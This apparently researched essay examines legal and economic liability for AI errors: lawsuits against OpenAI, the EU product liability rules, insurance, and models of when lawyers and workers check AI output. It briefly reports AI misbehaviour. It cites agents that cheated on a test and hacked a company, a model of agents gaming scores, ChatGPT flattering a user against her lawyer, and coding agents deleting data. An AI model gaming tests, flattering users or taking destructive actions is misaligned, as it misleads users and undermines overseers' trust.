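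Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims of safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states also accuse the company of falsely calling its product trustworthy and reliable, and list bad tax advice among the harms. The states did not agree to OpenAI's terms and were not careless themselves, so they avoid two of the main obstacles that users face. But a victory for the states would not necessarily compensate the people who followed the tax advice.

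No sanctioned lawyer appears to have sued the vendor of a legal research tool in a reported case. One reason may be that the amounts are small, since a lawyer fined $2,500 would spend more than that on the lawsuit. The lawyer would also have to argue publicly that it was reasonable to rely on citations a judge had just faulted them for not reading. Courts may also be unwilling to let a lawyer pass a penalty for professional misconduct on to a supplier.

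OpenAI has won a case about false output, though the plaintiff was not a user. The radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT wrongly told a journalist that Walters was involved in a lawsuit. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, relying partly on ChatGPT's warnings that its output could be wrong. The same warnings could count against a user who trusted an answer, perhaps more heavily, since the user had received them and Walters had not.

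### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In the most closely watched American case about a chatbot's legal help, the plaintiff also never used the chatbot. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability benefits claim with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and gave up any further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer reminded her that she couldn't.

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) recounts Nippon's allegations about what followed. Dela Torre uploaded the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT agreed that he had. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings, which included a fabricated citation.

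In March 2026, Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago, accusing it of interfering with the settlement, practising law without a licence and helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process. Nippon Life is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person", as RTÉ reports, and has no legal knowledge or skill. It also argued that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). Nippon replied that a company is responsible for the tool it makes. To support its claim that OpenAI's systems can act with intent, Nippon cited OpenAI's own description of AI agents that went to "extreme lengths" to cheat on a test and hacked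 another company. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

Kalish points out that Nippon relied on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 law specifically bans corporations from providing legal services. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is really about product design. On that view, ChatGPT would have been at fault even if its answers had been accurate, because it moved from giving legal information to acting as a lawyer.

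A win for Nippon would help harmed users only indirectly. It would establish that a provider can owe money for its chatbot's legal work, but Nippon never accepted OpenAI's terms or chose to trust ChatGPT. Dela Torre did both, which would count against her if she sued OpenAI herself. So would the fact that her lawyer had given her the correct answer before she asked for another. Nippon alleges that OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. OpenAI could cite that rule against later users who do what Dela Torre did, even if ChatGPT answered their questions.

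### The European Union's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some of these claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a commercial activity. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

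Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury, property damage, and lost or corrupted data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Property is not covered if the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, and data is not covered if the owner uses it professionally at all. A laptop used for both work and personal purposes is therefore covered, but a file used for both is not. People who can restore their data free of charge may have no loss to claim. Purely financial loss is not grounds for a claim on its own.

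Companies can't use contract terms to exclude or limit this liability, so a $100 cap would have no effect. Courts may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by neglecting to install an update. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the company owes the victim. If a hosting firm's missing safeguard worsened the harm from an agent's error, the victim could still recover the full amount from the agent's provider, less any reduction for the victim's own fault.

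The directive would help a European whose coding agent wiped a private photo archive, and quite possibly one in Winters's position. It would not help PocketOS, because PocketOS is a company and lost professional data. A fined lawyer, a dismissed reporter and a traveller who overpaid for a ticket have purely financial losses, so they would have to use national contract or negligence law. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that would have made some negligence claims involving AI easier to prove.

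Even a user who is physically injured may have no claim under the directive if the injury came from advice. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The author had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot user could argue that the defect is in the software that produced the advice, but no court has yet decided this under the new directive.

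### Two American bills

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people harmed by AI systems bring federal product liability claims against developers. A deployer would be liable in a developer's place if it had substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which would remove much of the protection that providers now have.

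Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would do nearly the opposite, protecting developers from lawsuits over errors made when a lawyer, doctor or other "learned professional" uses AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the system works and where it fails, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. Under this bill, Schwartz would have had no claim against OpenAI if the company had met those conditions. Craddock and Winters could still sue, because neither was using ChatGPT to provide a professional service to a client.

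New York legislators have considered a narrower bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. It could help self-represented litigants, who have no professional duty to check ChatGPT's answers.

### Insurance

Insurance can spread losses that providers and the law leave with the user. A lawyer's malpractice policy typically covers a client's claim for negligent work. Restrepo and colleagues explain that filing unverified AI citations is evidence of such negligence if it causes the client concrete harm, such as losing the case. But these policies usually exclude fines and sanctions, so the lawyer still has to pay a penalty like the one Castel imposed.

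Some insurers are also withdrawing from AI risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add to general business policies standard exclusions for generative AI drafted by the data company Verisk. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability. A firm that has accepted a provider's liability cap and has such an exclusion in its own policy would bear almost the whole loss.

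Insurers worry about moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) lists ways to counter it, including deductibles, premiums that reflect individual risk, and refusing cover to clients who don't follow safety practices. For instance, an insurer could cover AI-assisted court filings only if the firm keeps a record of who read each case.

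### Professional users or providers

One reason to leave losses with professionals is that they know what is at stake and the provider usually doesn't. A lawyer can use the same subscription to write a birthday poem or a brief in a $10 million lawsuit. For the lawsuit, the lawyer can charge more, insure against mistakes and spend longer checking the citations. If providers had to cover such losses, they would probably raise prices for everyone or stop answering legal questions. Refusals would hurt self-represented litigants most.

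Professionals can also negotiate with providers. OpenAI's promise to cover intellectual property claims suggests that a provider will accept a risk if enough customers care about it. A large law firm could offer to pay extra for a similar promise about citations. This argument is weaker for the small firms behind most faulty filings, which have little bargaining power and mostly accept standard terms.

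One argument for moving some of the loss to providers is that they control the product and can change it for everyone, while a user can only check individual answers. Providers also know more about how often the system fails, and Trout lists this kind of knowledge gap among the reasons market pressure does not make products safe enough.

Careless users would not escape responsibility, because comparative fault already makes them bear their own share of the loss. In the $100,000 example, the user loses $40,000 even if the provider takes on the AI's entire share. An enforceable cap on the provider's liability makes the user pay for the provider's fault as well, which is hard to justify by the user's duty to check.

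Providers can reply that no one knows how to build a model that never makes mistakes, so an error alone does not prove a defect. That defence is good when the error is in an answer to an open-ended question about diet or business strategy, but much less convincing when a safeguard would have been easy to add. For example, a legal research tool can check that a case exists in its own database before citing it, and a coding agent can ask for confirmation before deleting a storage volume.

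Lawyers' fines are therefore the clearest example of losses that the user should bear. A court could divide the cost of a deleted database or a client's lost claim according to each party's fault, as it would after a car accident, if the contract did not prevent it.

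## When it pays a user to check

One argument for leaving losses with users is that it gives them a reason to check. Castel fined the lawyers in *Mata* to deter others, and a user who could recover at most $240 from OpenAI would seem to have good reason to be careful. But users still have to weigh the possible loss against the effort of preventing it. As AI systems make fewer errors, the expected loss shrinks, while looking up a citation may take as long as before. A well-informed user may then sensibly stop checking, and the errors that get through may harm other people.

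### A brief with 20 citations

Suppose a lawyer uses an AI system to write a brief with 20 citations. Checking them all takes $500 worth of the lawyer's time and catches every fake. If the lawyer files a brief with a fake citation, somebody notices half the time, and the lawyer then loses $10,000. Each such brief also costs the client, the opponent and the court a total of $40,000.

If 2 per cent of citations are fake, the chance that all 20 in the brief are real is 0.98 to the power of 20, or 67 per cent, so the chance that it contains at least one fake is 33 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent of citations are fake, that chance falls to 2 per cent.

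| | 2% of citations are fake | 0.1% of citations are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the brief contains a fake | 33% | 2% |
| Lawyer's expected loss without checking | $1,660 | $99 |
| Other people's expected loss | $13,300 | $790 |
| Cost of checking | $500 | $500 |

Checking saves the lawyer money at the higher rate but not at the lower one, where it would cost $500 to avoid an expected loss of $99. Even at the lower rate, checking is worthwhile when everyone's losses are counted, because other people's expected loss of $790 alone exceeds the $500 cost. The lawyer gains from checking only if more than about one citation in 190 is fake, but there is an overall gain as long as the rate is above about one in 1,800. Between those two rates, a lawyer who considers only their own costs will file unchecked briefs that leave people worse off overall.

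A larger penalty could close the gap, but at a rate of 0.1 per cent, the lawyer would have to lose about $50,000 if caught. Better detection alone wouldn't be enough, since the expected loss would be only $198 even if somebody noticed every fake. Many real fines are smaller than the $10,000 in the example. With a penalty of $2,500, the amount Hersh paid, checking wouldn't pay even at 2 per cent. But a sanctioned lawyer also risks a suspension, a public ruling and lost clients, which may well cost more than the fine.

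Most of the sanctioned lawyers could not have used this arithmetic to justify not checking. Even the best commercial legal tool in the evaluation that Demir cites hallucinated on 17 per cent of queries, and checking would have been worthwhile in the example at a tenth of that rate per citation. The average rate can also understate the risk in a particular case. Schwartz needed precedents for a point that had little support, and a system asked for cases that don't exist is presumably more likely to invent some.

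The lawyer does best by checking either all of the citations or none. Each check costs $25. If 0.1 per cent of citations are fake, a check saves only about $5. If 2 per cent are fake, every check is worth making, and the saving rises from $68 for the first check to $100 for the last. It rises because the penalty is the same for one fake as for several, so removing one helps only if the rest of the brief is clean.

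Spot checks also take more work as documents get longer. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a document that is equally likely to contain two false claims or none. If the checks find no errors, a reader must have examined 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, to be at least 80 per cent sure that the document has no false claims. To be 90 per cent sure, the reader must have examined 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80. The calculation assumes that every claim is equally suspect and that every check is perfect. An experienced lawyer can do better by starting with the citations that look too convenient. Sampling is also more likely to find fakes that come in clusters, like those in *Mata*.

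### What happens to checking as AI improves

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this decision more generally. A worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system, and how much effort to spend checking the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. The surplus from checking is:

*AI's error rate × value of catching an error × share of errors caught − cost of checking*

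In their default numbers, a success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure is worth −6, so turning a failure into a success is worth 14. The worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time by hand. Suppose doing the task by hand takes 2.5 off the worker's payoff, which they call the execution cost. Catching an error and redoing the task by hand is then worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. Each unit of checking effort takes 1 off the payoff.

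The share of errors a worker catches is 1 − 1/(1 + 2 × skill × effort), where skill is the worker's ability to detect errors. The first bit of effort finds the easiest errors, and each further bit finds fewer. When the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, catching every error would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8. The first bit of effort is then worth 2.8 × 2 × skill per unit, which is enough to justify checking only if skill is above 0.18. When the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, catching every error would be worth only 0.8, and checking is worthwhile only if skill is above 0.63. A worker with a skill of 0.4 therefore checks the less accurate AI but not the more accurate one.

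When the AI is 65 per cent accurate, this worker puts 0.62 units of effort into checking and catches a third of the errors. The effort shrinks as the AI improves and reaches zero at an accuracy of about 84 per cent. But the worker's success rate rises throughout, from 74 per cent when checking the 65 per cent accurate AI to 90 per cent when using a 90 per cent accurate AI without checking. A fall in checking is therefore weak evidence of harm unless the remaining errors have also become more serious.

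*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. If workers are equally good at judging AI output, their optimal effort never increases as the AI's quality improves.

### Why behaviour can jump

The worker above reduces checking gradually but delegates either all tasks or none. In the basic model all tasks are alike, so if one is worth delegating, the rest are too.

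A second worker has a detection skill of only 0.1 but can do the task by hand at a cost of 1.3. When the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, this worker does everything by hand and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. When the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, the worker delegates everything, checks nothing and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The better AI therefore lowers the worker's success rate, but the worker is still better off, because the saved labour is worth 1.3 and the extra failures lose them 0.7.

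Checking can also stop suddenly if getting started takes work, such as opening a legal database and reading into an unfamiliar area of law. Huang and colleagues find such jumps when they make the first bit of effort unusually hard or unproductive. With a fixed cost of 0.1 added to checking, the first worker drops from 0.35 units of effort to none when the AI is right about 74 per cent of the time. The success rate then falls from about 79 to 74 per cent, and doesn't recover until the AI reaches 79 per cent by itself. An employer would have little warning, since the only visible change is that the AI has become slightly better.

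Real behaviour is probably smoother, because tasks differ in difficulty and a worker may delegate only some of them. When Huang and colleagues add these features, the boundaries become less sharp, but some workers who are poor at detecting errors still delegate too much.

In the model, delegation harms the employer because the employer has a stake of 26 in each task and the worker has 14, and because the employer counts only 30 per cent of the worker's effort as a cost. If the two had the same stakes and costs, whatever suited the worker would also suit the employer, even if the worker checked nothing. The claim that bearing the whole loss gives a user enough reason to check is therefore right if nobody else is hurt and the user knows how reliable the system is.

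The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, but the first worker thinks it is right 90 per cent of the time. They check nothing and succeed 65 per cent of the time, when they would have succeeded 75 per cent of the time by hand. The man who ate bromide had a strong reason to check, because he bore almost all of the harm himself, but he apparently did not know that the swap was dangerous.

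An employer could keep the first worker checking an AI that is 90 per cent accurate by raising their stake in each task from 14 to more than 20, or by paying them more than 0.36 for each unit of checking effort. Paying for effort requires the employer to see it, for example in a record of who read which case. Neither method helps a worker who has no time. In the model, a tight time limit prevents workers from doing the task by hand even if they would rather, and those with little detection skill delegate without checking.

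Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on a clinician reading chest X-rays. Across 38 cases, the clinician got every finding right in 45 per cent of them when working alone and 40 per cent when shown the AI's output. The AI alone got every finding right in 37 per cent. They estimate that the clinician caught only 9 per cent of the AI's errors and would have done better to ignore the AI. Data from one clinician can't confirm the model, and Huang and colleagues don't present the exercise as a test. They also removed cases in which the clinician appeared to overrule the AI when it was correct, because the model assumes that checkers never do this.

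The model also covers only one task at a time and assumes that a user's skill at finding errors is fixed. A worker who delegates everything for a year may lose some of that skill, which would make returning to careful checking harder than the model implies.

### When both sides can take care

So far the AI's accuracy has been a given, but providers can also spend money to prevent losses. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* offers a way to compare their efforts with the user's. He judges legal rules by how well they encourage people to reduce accident losses. In a bilateral accident, where both the injurer and the victim can take care, the aim is to minimise the total of what both spend on care and the losses that still occur.

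Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes a customer's data. The provider can add a confirmation step at a cost of $60 per customer, and the customer can keep a separate backup for $80. These invented figures give four possible outcomes:

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Provider only | $60 | $200 | $260 |
| User only | $80 | $200 | $280 |
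| Both | $140 | $50 | $190 |

The best outcome is for both the provider and its users to take care. If users bear every loss, they keep backups, but the provider has no legal reason to spend $60 on the confirmation step, and the total cost is $280. If the provider must fully compensate users for every loss, it adds the confirmation step, but users have no financial reason to keep backups, and the total cost is $260.

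A negligence rule can achieve the best outcome. The provider adds the step to avoid liability, and users then bear the remaining loss, so they keep backups. Strict liability also works if careless users lose their claims. Users then keep backups to protect their claims, and the provider adds the step to reduce what it pays. In the standard theory, comparative fault can give both sides the same incentives.

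These results assume that a court can tell how much care was reasonable and whether each side took it. That is plausible for a missing confirmation step but much less so for a chatbot's general tendency to invent things, because a judge would have to decide how low the error rate should have been and what a lower rate would have cost. If the court sets the standard too low, the provider has no reason to take more care than it requires.

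The theory also distinguishes how carefully people act from how often they act. A provider that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the losses that remain, so it has no legal reason to stop its system from answering the riskiest questions. It would have a reason if it had to pay for those losses, but careful users would then have less reason to limit how often they ask. No ordinary liability rule gives both sides the right incentive to limit their activity, because the provider and the user can't each bear the full remaining loss.

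Users would still have some reason to be careful even if providers were liable for everything, because compensation rarely covers the whole loss. A refund would not have given Crane back the days he spent rebuilding bookings, or restored a sanctioned lawyer's reputation.

Providers may also take care without the threat of liability if their victims are their own customers. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2024) treats these victims separately from strangers. In the example, the confirmation step saves a customer with a backup an expected $150 and costs the provider $60, so an informed customer would pay $100 more for the safer agent. But this depends on customers knowing how often each product fails. Hylton (2013) notes that Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky found the case for product liability weak for a wide range of products, and that John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky published a reply.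 The market argument seems weak for chatbots, whose users rarely see error rates for the kind of question they ask. It is stronger for large firms that can test a tool before buying it.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi proposed the simpler rule that a loss should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) turns this idea into a legal test. Under the older Learned Hand test, a court decides whether a precaution would have cost less than the losses it was expected to prevent. Under Hirschoff and Calabresi's test, the court instead decides which party was better placed to make that comparison and act on it. The judge would not need to work out the right amount of care, because the party bearing the loss would have a reason to do so.

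The cheapest cost avoider depends on the error. If a legal research company can check that a case exists for a cent, it can screen all 20 citations for 20 cents, while the lawyer would spend $500 checking them. The company is then the cheapest cost avoider for invented cases. The lawyer is better placed to decide whether a real case supports the argument, because the lawyer knows the argument and has to read the case anyway to use it well. For PocketOS's loss, the cheapest cost avoider may have been Railway, rather than the user or the AI provider, because Railway could extend a delay it already used for other deletions.

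The idea works less well when both sides ought to act. In the table, the provider can reduce losses most cheaply, but placing the whole loss on it leaves the total at $260, compared with $190 if both sides took care. A court that divides losses by fault can encourage both to take care, but it must make the detailed judgments that Hirschoff and Calabresi wanted to avoid.

### Reputation as a substitute for liability

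A seller that loses a customer after every error has a reason to check its answers even if no court will make it pay. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a market in which companies buy answers from AI models and resell them to users. Each company chooses an AI model and how much effort to spend checking answers. Users can't see that effort, but they notice any hallucination and leave for good.

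The seller checks answers only if it values future business and each customer is profitable enough to be worth keeping. In the paper's example, a model that hallucinates 20 per cent of the time costs the seller 0.05 per answer, and one unit of checking effort costs 0.125 and roughly halves the error rate. The seller has to charge about 0.36, more than twice its total costs, because at a lower price it would save more by skipping the check than it would lose by disappointing a customer.

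Checking rises with the share of users who have a lot to lose. Iyidogan and Ozkes therefore expect tools for law and medicine to be better checked and more expensive. In their example, sellers use the cheaper model and compensate with more checking when fewer than 26 per cent of users have a lot to lose. Above that share, sellers pay 0.30 per answer for a model that hallucinates 13 per cent of the time.

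The evaluation that Demir cites fits the model only partly. Lawyers have a lot at stake and buy specialist tools, but in 2024 those tools hallucinated on a large share of queries. Their sellers may have checked more than the makers of general chatbots, as the model predicts, but not nearly enough for a user to rely on the output.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that users notice every hallucination, which neither Deloitte nor the bromide patient did. A seller is unlikely to lose a customer over an error the customer never discovers. On the other hand, the model assumes that new customers know nothing about a seller's past mistakes. A widely reported failure like Crane's can drive away people who were not affected, which makes reputation more powerful than the model suggests.

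This discipline also weakens as models become more accurate. If the underlying model hallucinates only 1 per cent of the time, a seller that skips its checks will rarely be caught. Under the paper's formula, the profit needed to sustain one unit of effort rises from about 0.19 per answer to about 1.43. Users may not want to pay that much to reduce an already small risk.

### Whether the market supplies too little checking

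Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that markets will supply too little checking as AI improves. AI makes work cheaper to produce, but checking it requires human time and experience, which remain scarce. A company skips a check that costs more than the company expects to lose without it, and everybody else bears the remaining risk. The lawyer in the first example skips the check when 0.1 per cent of citations are fake.

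Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make deployers pay for the harm they cause, which would raise the amount worth spending on checks. In the example, even full compensation would fall slightly short. A lawyer who also had to pay the other people's $40,000 would lose $50,000 if caught, but the expected loss would be only $495 because half of the fakes go unnoticed. The penalty has to exceed the harm to make up for the errors that nobody catches.

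Another reason they give for under-supply is that a record of how AI systems fail is useful to everybody, but the company that compiles it bears the cost and may prefer to keep it private. This applies even when a failure harms only the user. A founder who discovers that an agent ignores its instructions can protect other founders by publishing this, but gains little from it.

The other reason is that junior staff learn to check work by doing routine work, which AI is taking over. In their model, the cost of checking is inversely proportional to experience. If the time spent on routine work halved and no training replaced it, experience would eventually halve and the cost of checking would double. Checking the brief would then cost $1,000, and the lawyer would stop checking if fewer than about 1.1 per cent of citations were fake, up from 0.5 per cent.

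The argument depends on checking staying expensive. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that AI can check AI cheaply, but assume that the checker will tend to share the blind spots of the system it checks. That is a danger when a chatbot judges its own answer, as ChatGPT did when Schwartz asked about *Varghese*. The tools from Free Law Project avoid this problem by comparing citations with a database of real cases. If such tools brought the cost of checking the brief below $99, it would pay the lawyer to check even at a fabrication rate of 0.1 per cent. A lawyer would still have to spend time checking whether the brief misrepresents real cases, because the tools would not catch that.

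*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that companies always buy too little checking. In its model of a whole economy, AI agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to tasks that only earn a good score. Companies can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that makes diversion less rewarding. Each company decides how much to buy based on the current wage. When they all buy more, useful output grows, companies compete for the same workers, and wages rise, so each company gains less than it expected.

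If diversion creates no wider danger, companies buy somewhat too much verification. If it raises the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy, verification also protects other companies, and each company may buy too much or too little. With that wider risk, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification makes people better off. The result depends on a fixed supply of workers and on wages that respond to what every company does. It has little bearing on one lawyer's brief, where a fake citation directly burdens the opponent who has to expose it.

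## Whether penalties make people check

The calculations about checking depend on people taking more care when they have more to lose. Experiments with AI advice partly support this. People paid for accuracy follow wrong advice less often than people who aren't, but they still do worse than people with the same incentive but no AI. Court records are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many filings use AI without trouble.

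### Paying people to doubt the AI

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some could also consult an AI model, which almost always got these questions wrong. The researchers chose such questions because following a reliable AI's advice is sensible, which would have made over-reliance hard to tell from good judgment.

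In the first experiment, with 314 people, participants without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those with AI declined 6 per cent. In a repeat with 310 people, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

Three larger experiments added money. Half of the participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In one of these experiments, with 843 people, a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question:

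| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

The money made people more careful. Those with AI consulted it on about 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake, and got more answers right. But they declined to answer only a fifth as often as people who had money at stake and no AI. Under the payment rule, an average participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents without it.

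In an experiment with 812 people, the money was mentioned only at the start and did not significantly affect how often they declined questions. With no money at stake, participants reported an average confidence of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. In the last experiment, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines. Putting money at stake there raised the share of questions that people declined from 1 to 7 per cent.

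Marcoccia and colleagues expected AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no reliable sign of this. The incentive's effect was in the direction the theory predicts, but much smaller than the effect of having an answer available.

The sums were tiny, and a lawyer who could lose $10,000 may well respond more strongly, though the lawyer's loss is uncertain and months away. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere, so the experiments measure how much people trusted the AI rather than how much they checked it.

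Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported similar results for older kinds of automation in 2000. As Marcoccia and colleagues summarise the study, holding people accountable for accuracy reduced both automation bias, or over-reliance on automated aids, and commission errors, in which a person follows a recommendation despite evidence against it.

A newer experiment got a larger effect by combining money with feedback. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people logic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. They secretly programmed a chatbot to be right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. In their third experiment, with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When these participants consulted the chatbot, they rejected its wrong answers 42 per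 cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

The chatbot's errors still lowered participants' scores. With money and feedback, they solved 64 per cent of the puzzles without the chatbot, but only 46 per cent when it was available and wrong.

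The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because the same people received both. Outside the laboratory, users often stand to lose something if the AI is wrong but aren't told when it is. A lawyer who files a citation the AI invented, and isn't caught, may wrongly conclude that checking is unnecessary.

Warnings seem to achieve less than either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews an experiment with 400 people that tested three ways to reduce over-reliance, including a permanent disclaimer. It concludes that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. It adds that making advice harder to use can reduce reliance without helping people tell good advice from bad.

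### Have sanctions failed?

Alberto Rodriguez, who teaches legal writing at Brooklyn Law School, argues that fines have not deterred American lawyers from filing invented authorities. His *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reviews about 50 federal decisions involving Rule 11. The fines ranged from $250 to $7,500. Orders to pay the other side's legal fees were rarer but often larger, with one reaching $85,567.75. Some judges agree with him, including one who wrote in May 2025 that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent".

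In deterrence theory, a punishment works better if it is certain, severe and quick. Rodriguez proposes changes to Rule 11 on all three counts:

- **Certainty.** In the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court area that includes New York, a judge who raises the problem without a request from the other side must find bad faith. A lawyer for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, therefore escaped a sanction over three fake cases that he honestly believed another lawyer had found. Rodriguez would make unreasonable conduct enough everywhere.
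- **Severity.** Judges could order a lawyer to pay the opponent's legal fees even if the opponent had not asked for sanctions.
- **Speed.** An opponent who wants sanctions must currently give the other side 21 days to withdraw the faulty document, and a lawyer who does so avoids a penalty. Rodriguez would remove this protection for hallucinations.

The last change could backfire. A lawyer who discovers a fake citation after filing now has a good reason to withdraw it. Without the protection, the lawyer might say nothing and hope nobody notices. But opponents would have more reason to report fakes, since they could recover the cost of exposing them.

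The number of cases grew up to early 2026, which is the main evidence that sanctions have failed, but wider use of AI could explain much of the increase. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54 per cent of lawyers at private American firms said they used generative AI at work. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found in *Who Checks the Citations?* that newer ChatGPT models also put more citations in each document, which creates more opportunities for error.

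Detection has probably improved too. Judges have learned to recognise the signs, and opponents have a reason to look for them. After Gordon Rees, a large firm, was accused a second time of filing hallucinations, Patrice (2026) wrote in *Am Law 100 Firm Accused of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* that opponents would now examine its citations "with a jeweler's loupe". More people also know where to report a case since Charlotin started his database. Many of the people who file hallucinations are self-represented litigants, who may never have heard that lawyers are fined for it.

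The count can rise even when fines reduce the failure rate. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 40,000 two years later. Fear of fines makes more of them check, so the share of briefs with a fake falls from 2 to 1 per cent. But the share of those faulty briefs that end up in a database rises from 30 to 60 per cent. The database would then hold 60 cases from the first year and 240 from the later one, four times as many, even though the fines had halved the failure rate.

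For the same reason, the fall in cases during 2026, which Charlotin attributes mainly to better AI tools, doesn't prove that penalties have started to work. The removals and suspensions described in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* date from June, after cases had begun to fall. Rodriguez's review runs to late 2025 and mostly covers fines of a few thousand dollars, so it provides little evidence on whether the threat of suspension deters anyone.

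Oliver Roberts, a law professor and founder of an AI company, argues in Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026) that nobody can tell whether larger sanctions work, because the federal courts don't collect the figures. Roberts wants Congress to make the courts' administrative office publish them, as it already does for some bankruptcy sanctions. That would give a better list of penalties, but it still wouldn't show how many filings used AI safely.

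A better test would take random samples of filings from before and after a court introduced heavier penalties, and check every citation whether or not anyone had complained. Comparing the change with that in courts that kept their old penalties would help separate the effect of the penalties from improvements in AI. The researchers would also need to know which filings used AI, since lawyers might respond to a penalty by avoiding AI instead of checking its output.

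### What lawyers say went wrong

Lawyers' explanations suggest that many weren't weighing a fine against the effort of checking. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* draws on court records from dozens of cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologised. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants. One in Indiana had three days to file a brief, gave it to a paralegal and didn't review the draft carefully. A Florida lawyer, working for free and with little experience of appeals, hired a freelance paralegal and didn't read the cases in the draft. A New York lawyer whose husband had recently died didn't check a clerk's citations.

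Other lawyers did not understand the tools. One in South Carolina admitted to "a naïve understanding of the technology". A Louisiana lawyer said she had verified her citations with an AI-assisted Westlaw product instead of the ordinary Westlaw database. beSpacific's *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* reproduces part of a later Ars Technica review, which found that the most common excuse was not knowing that anyone had used AI on the filing.

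These lawyers were asking for leniency, and judges didn't believe all of them. If their explanations are broadly true, though, heavier fines would help more in some cases than in others. A fine could persuade a supervising lawyer to read an assistant's citations, but it can't deter someone who doesn't know that the tool invents cases, unless they have already heard of other people being fined.

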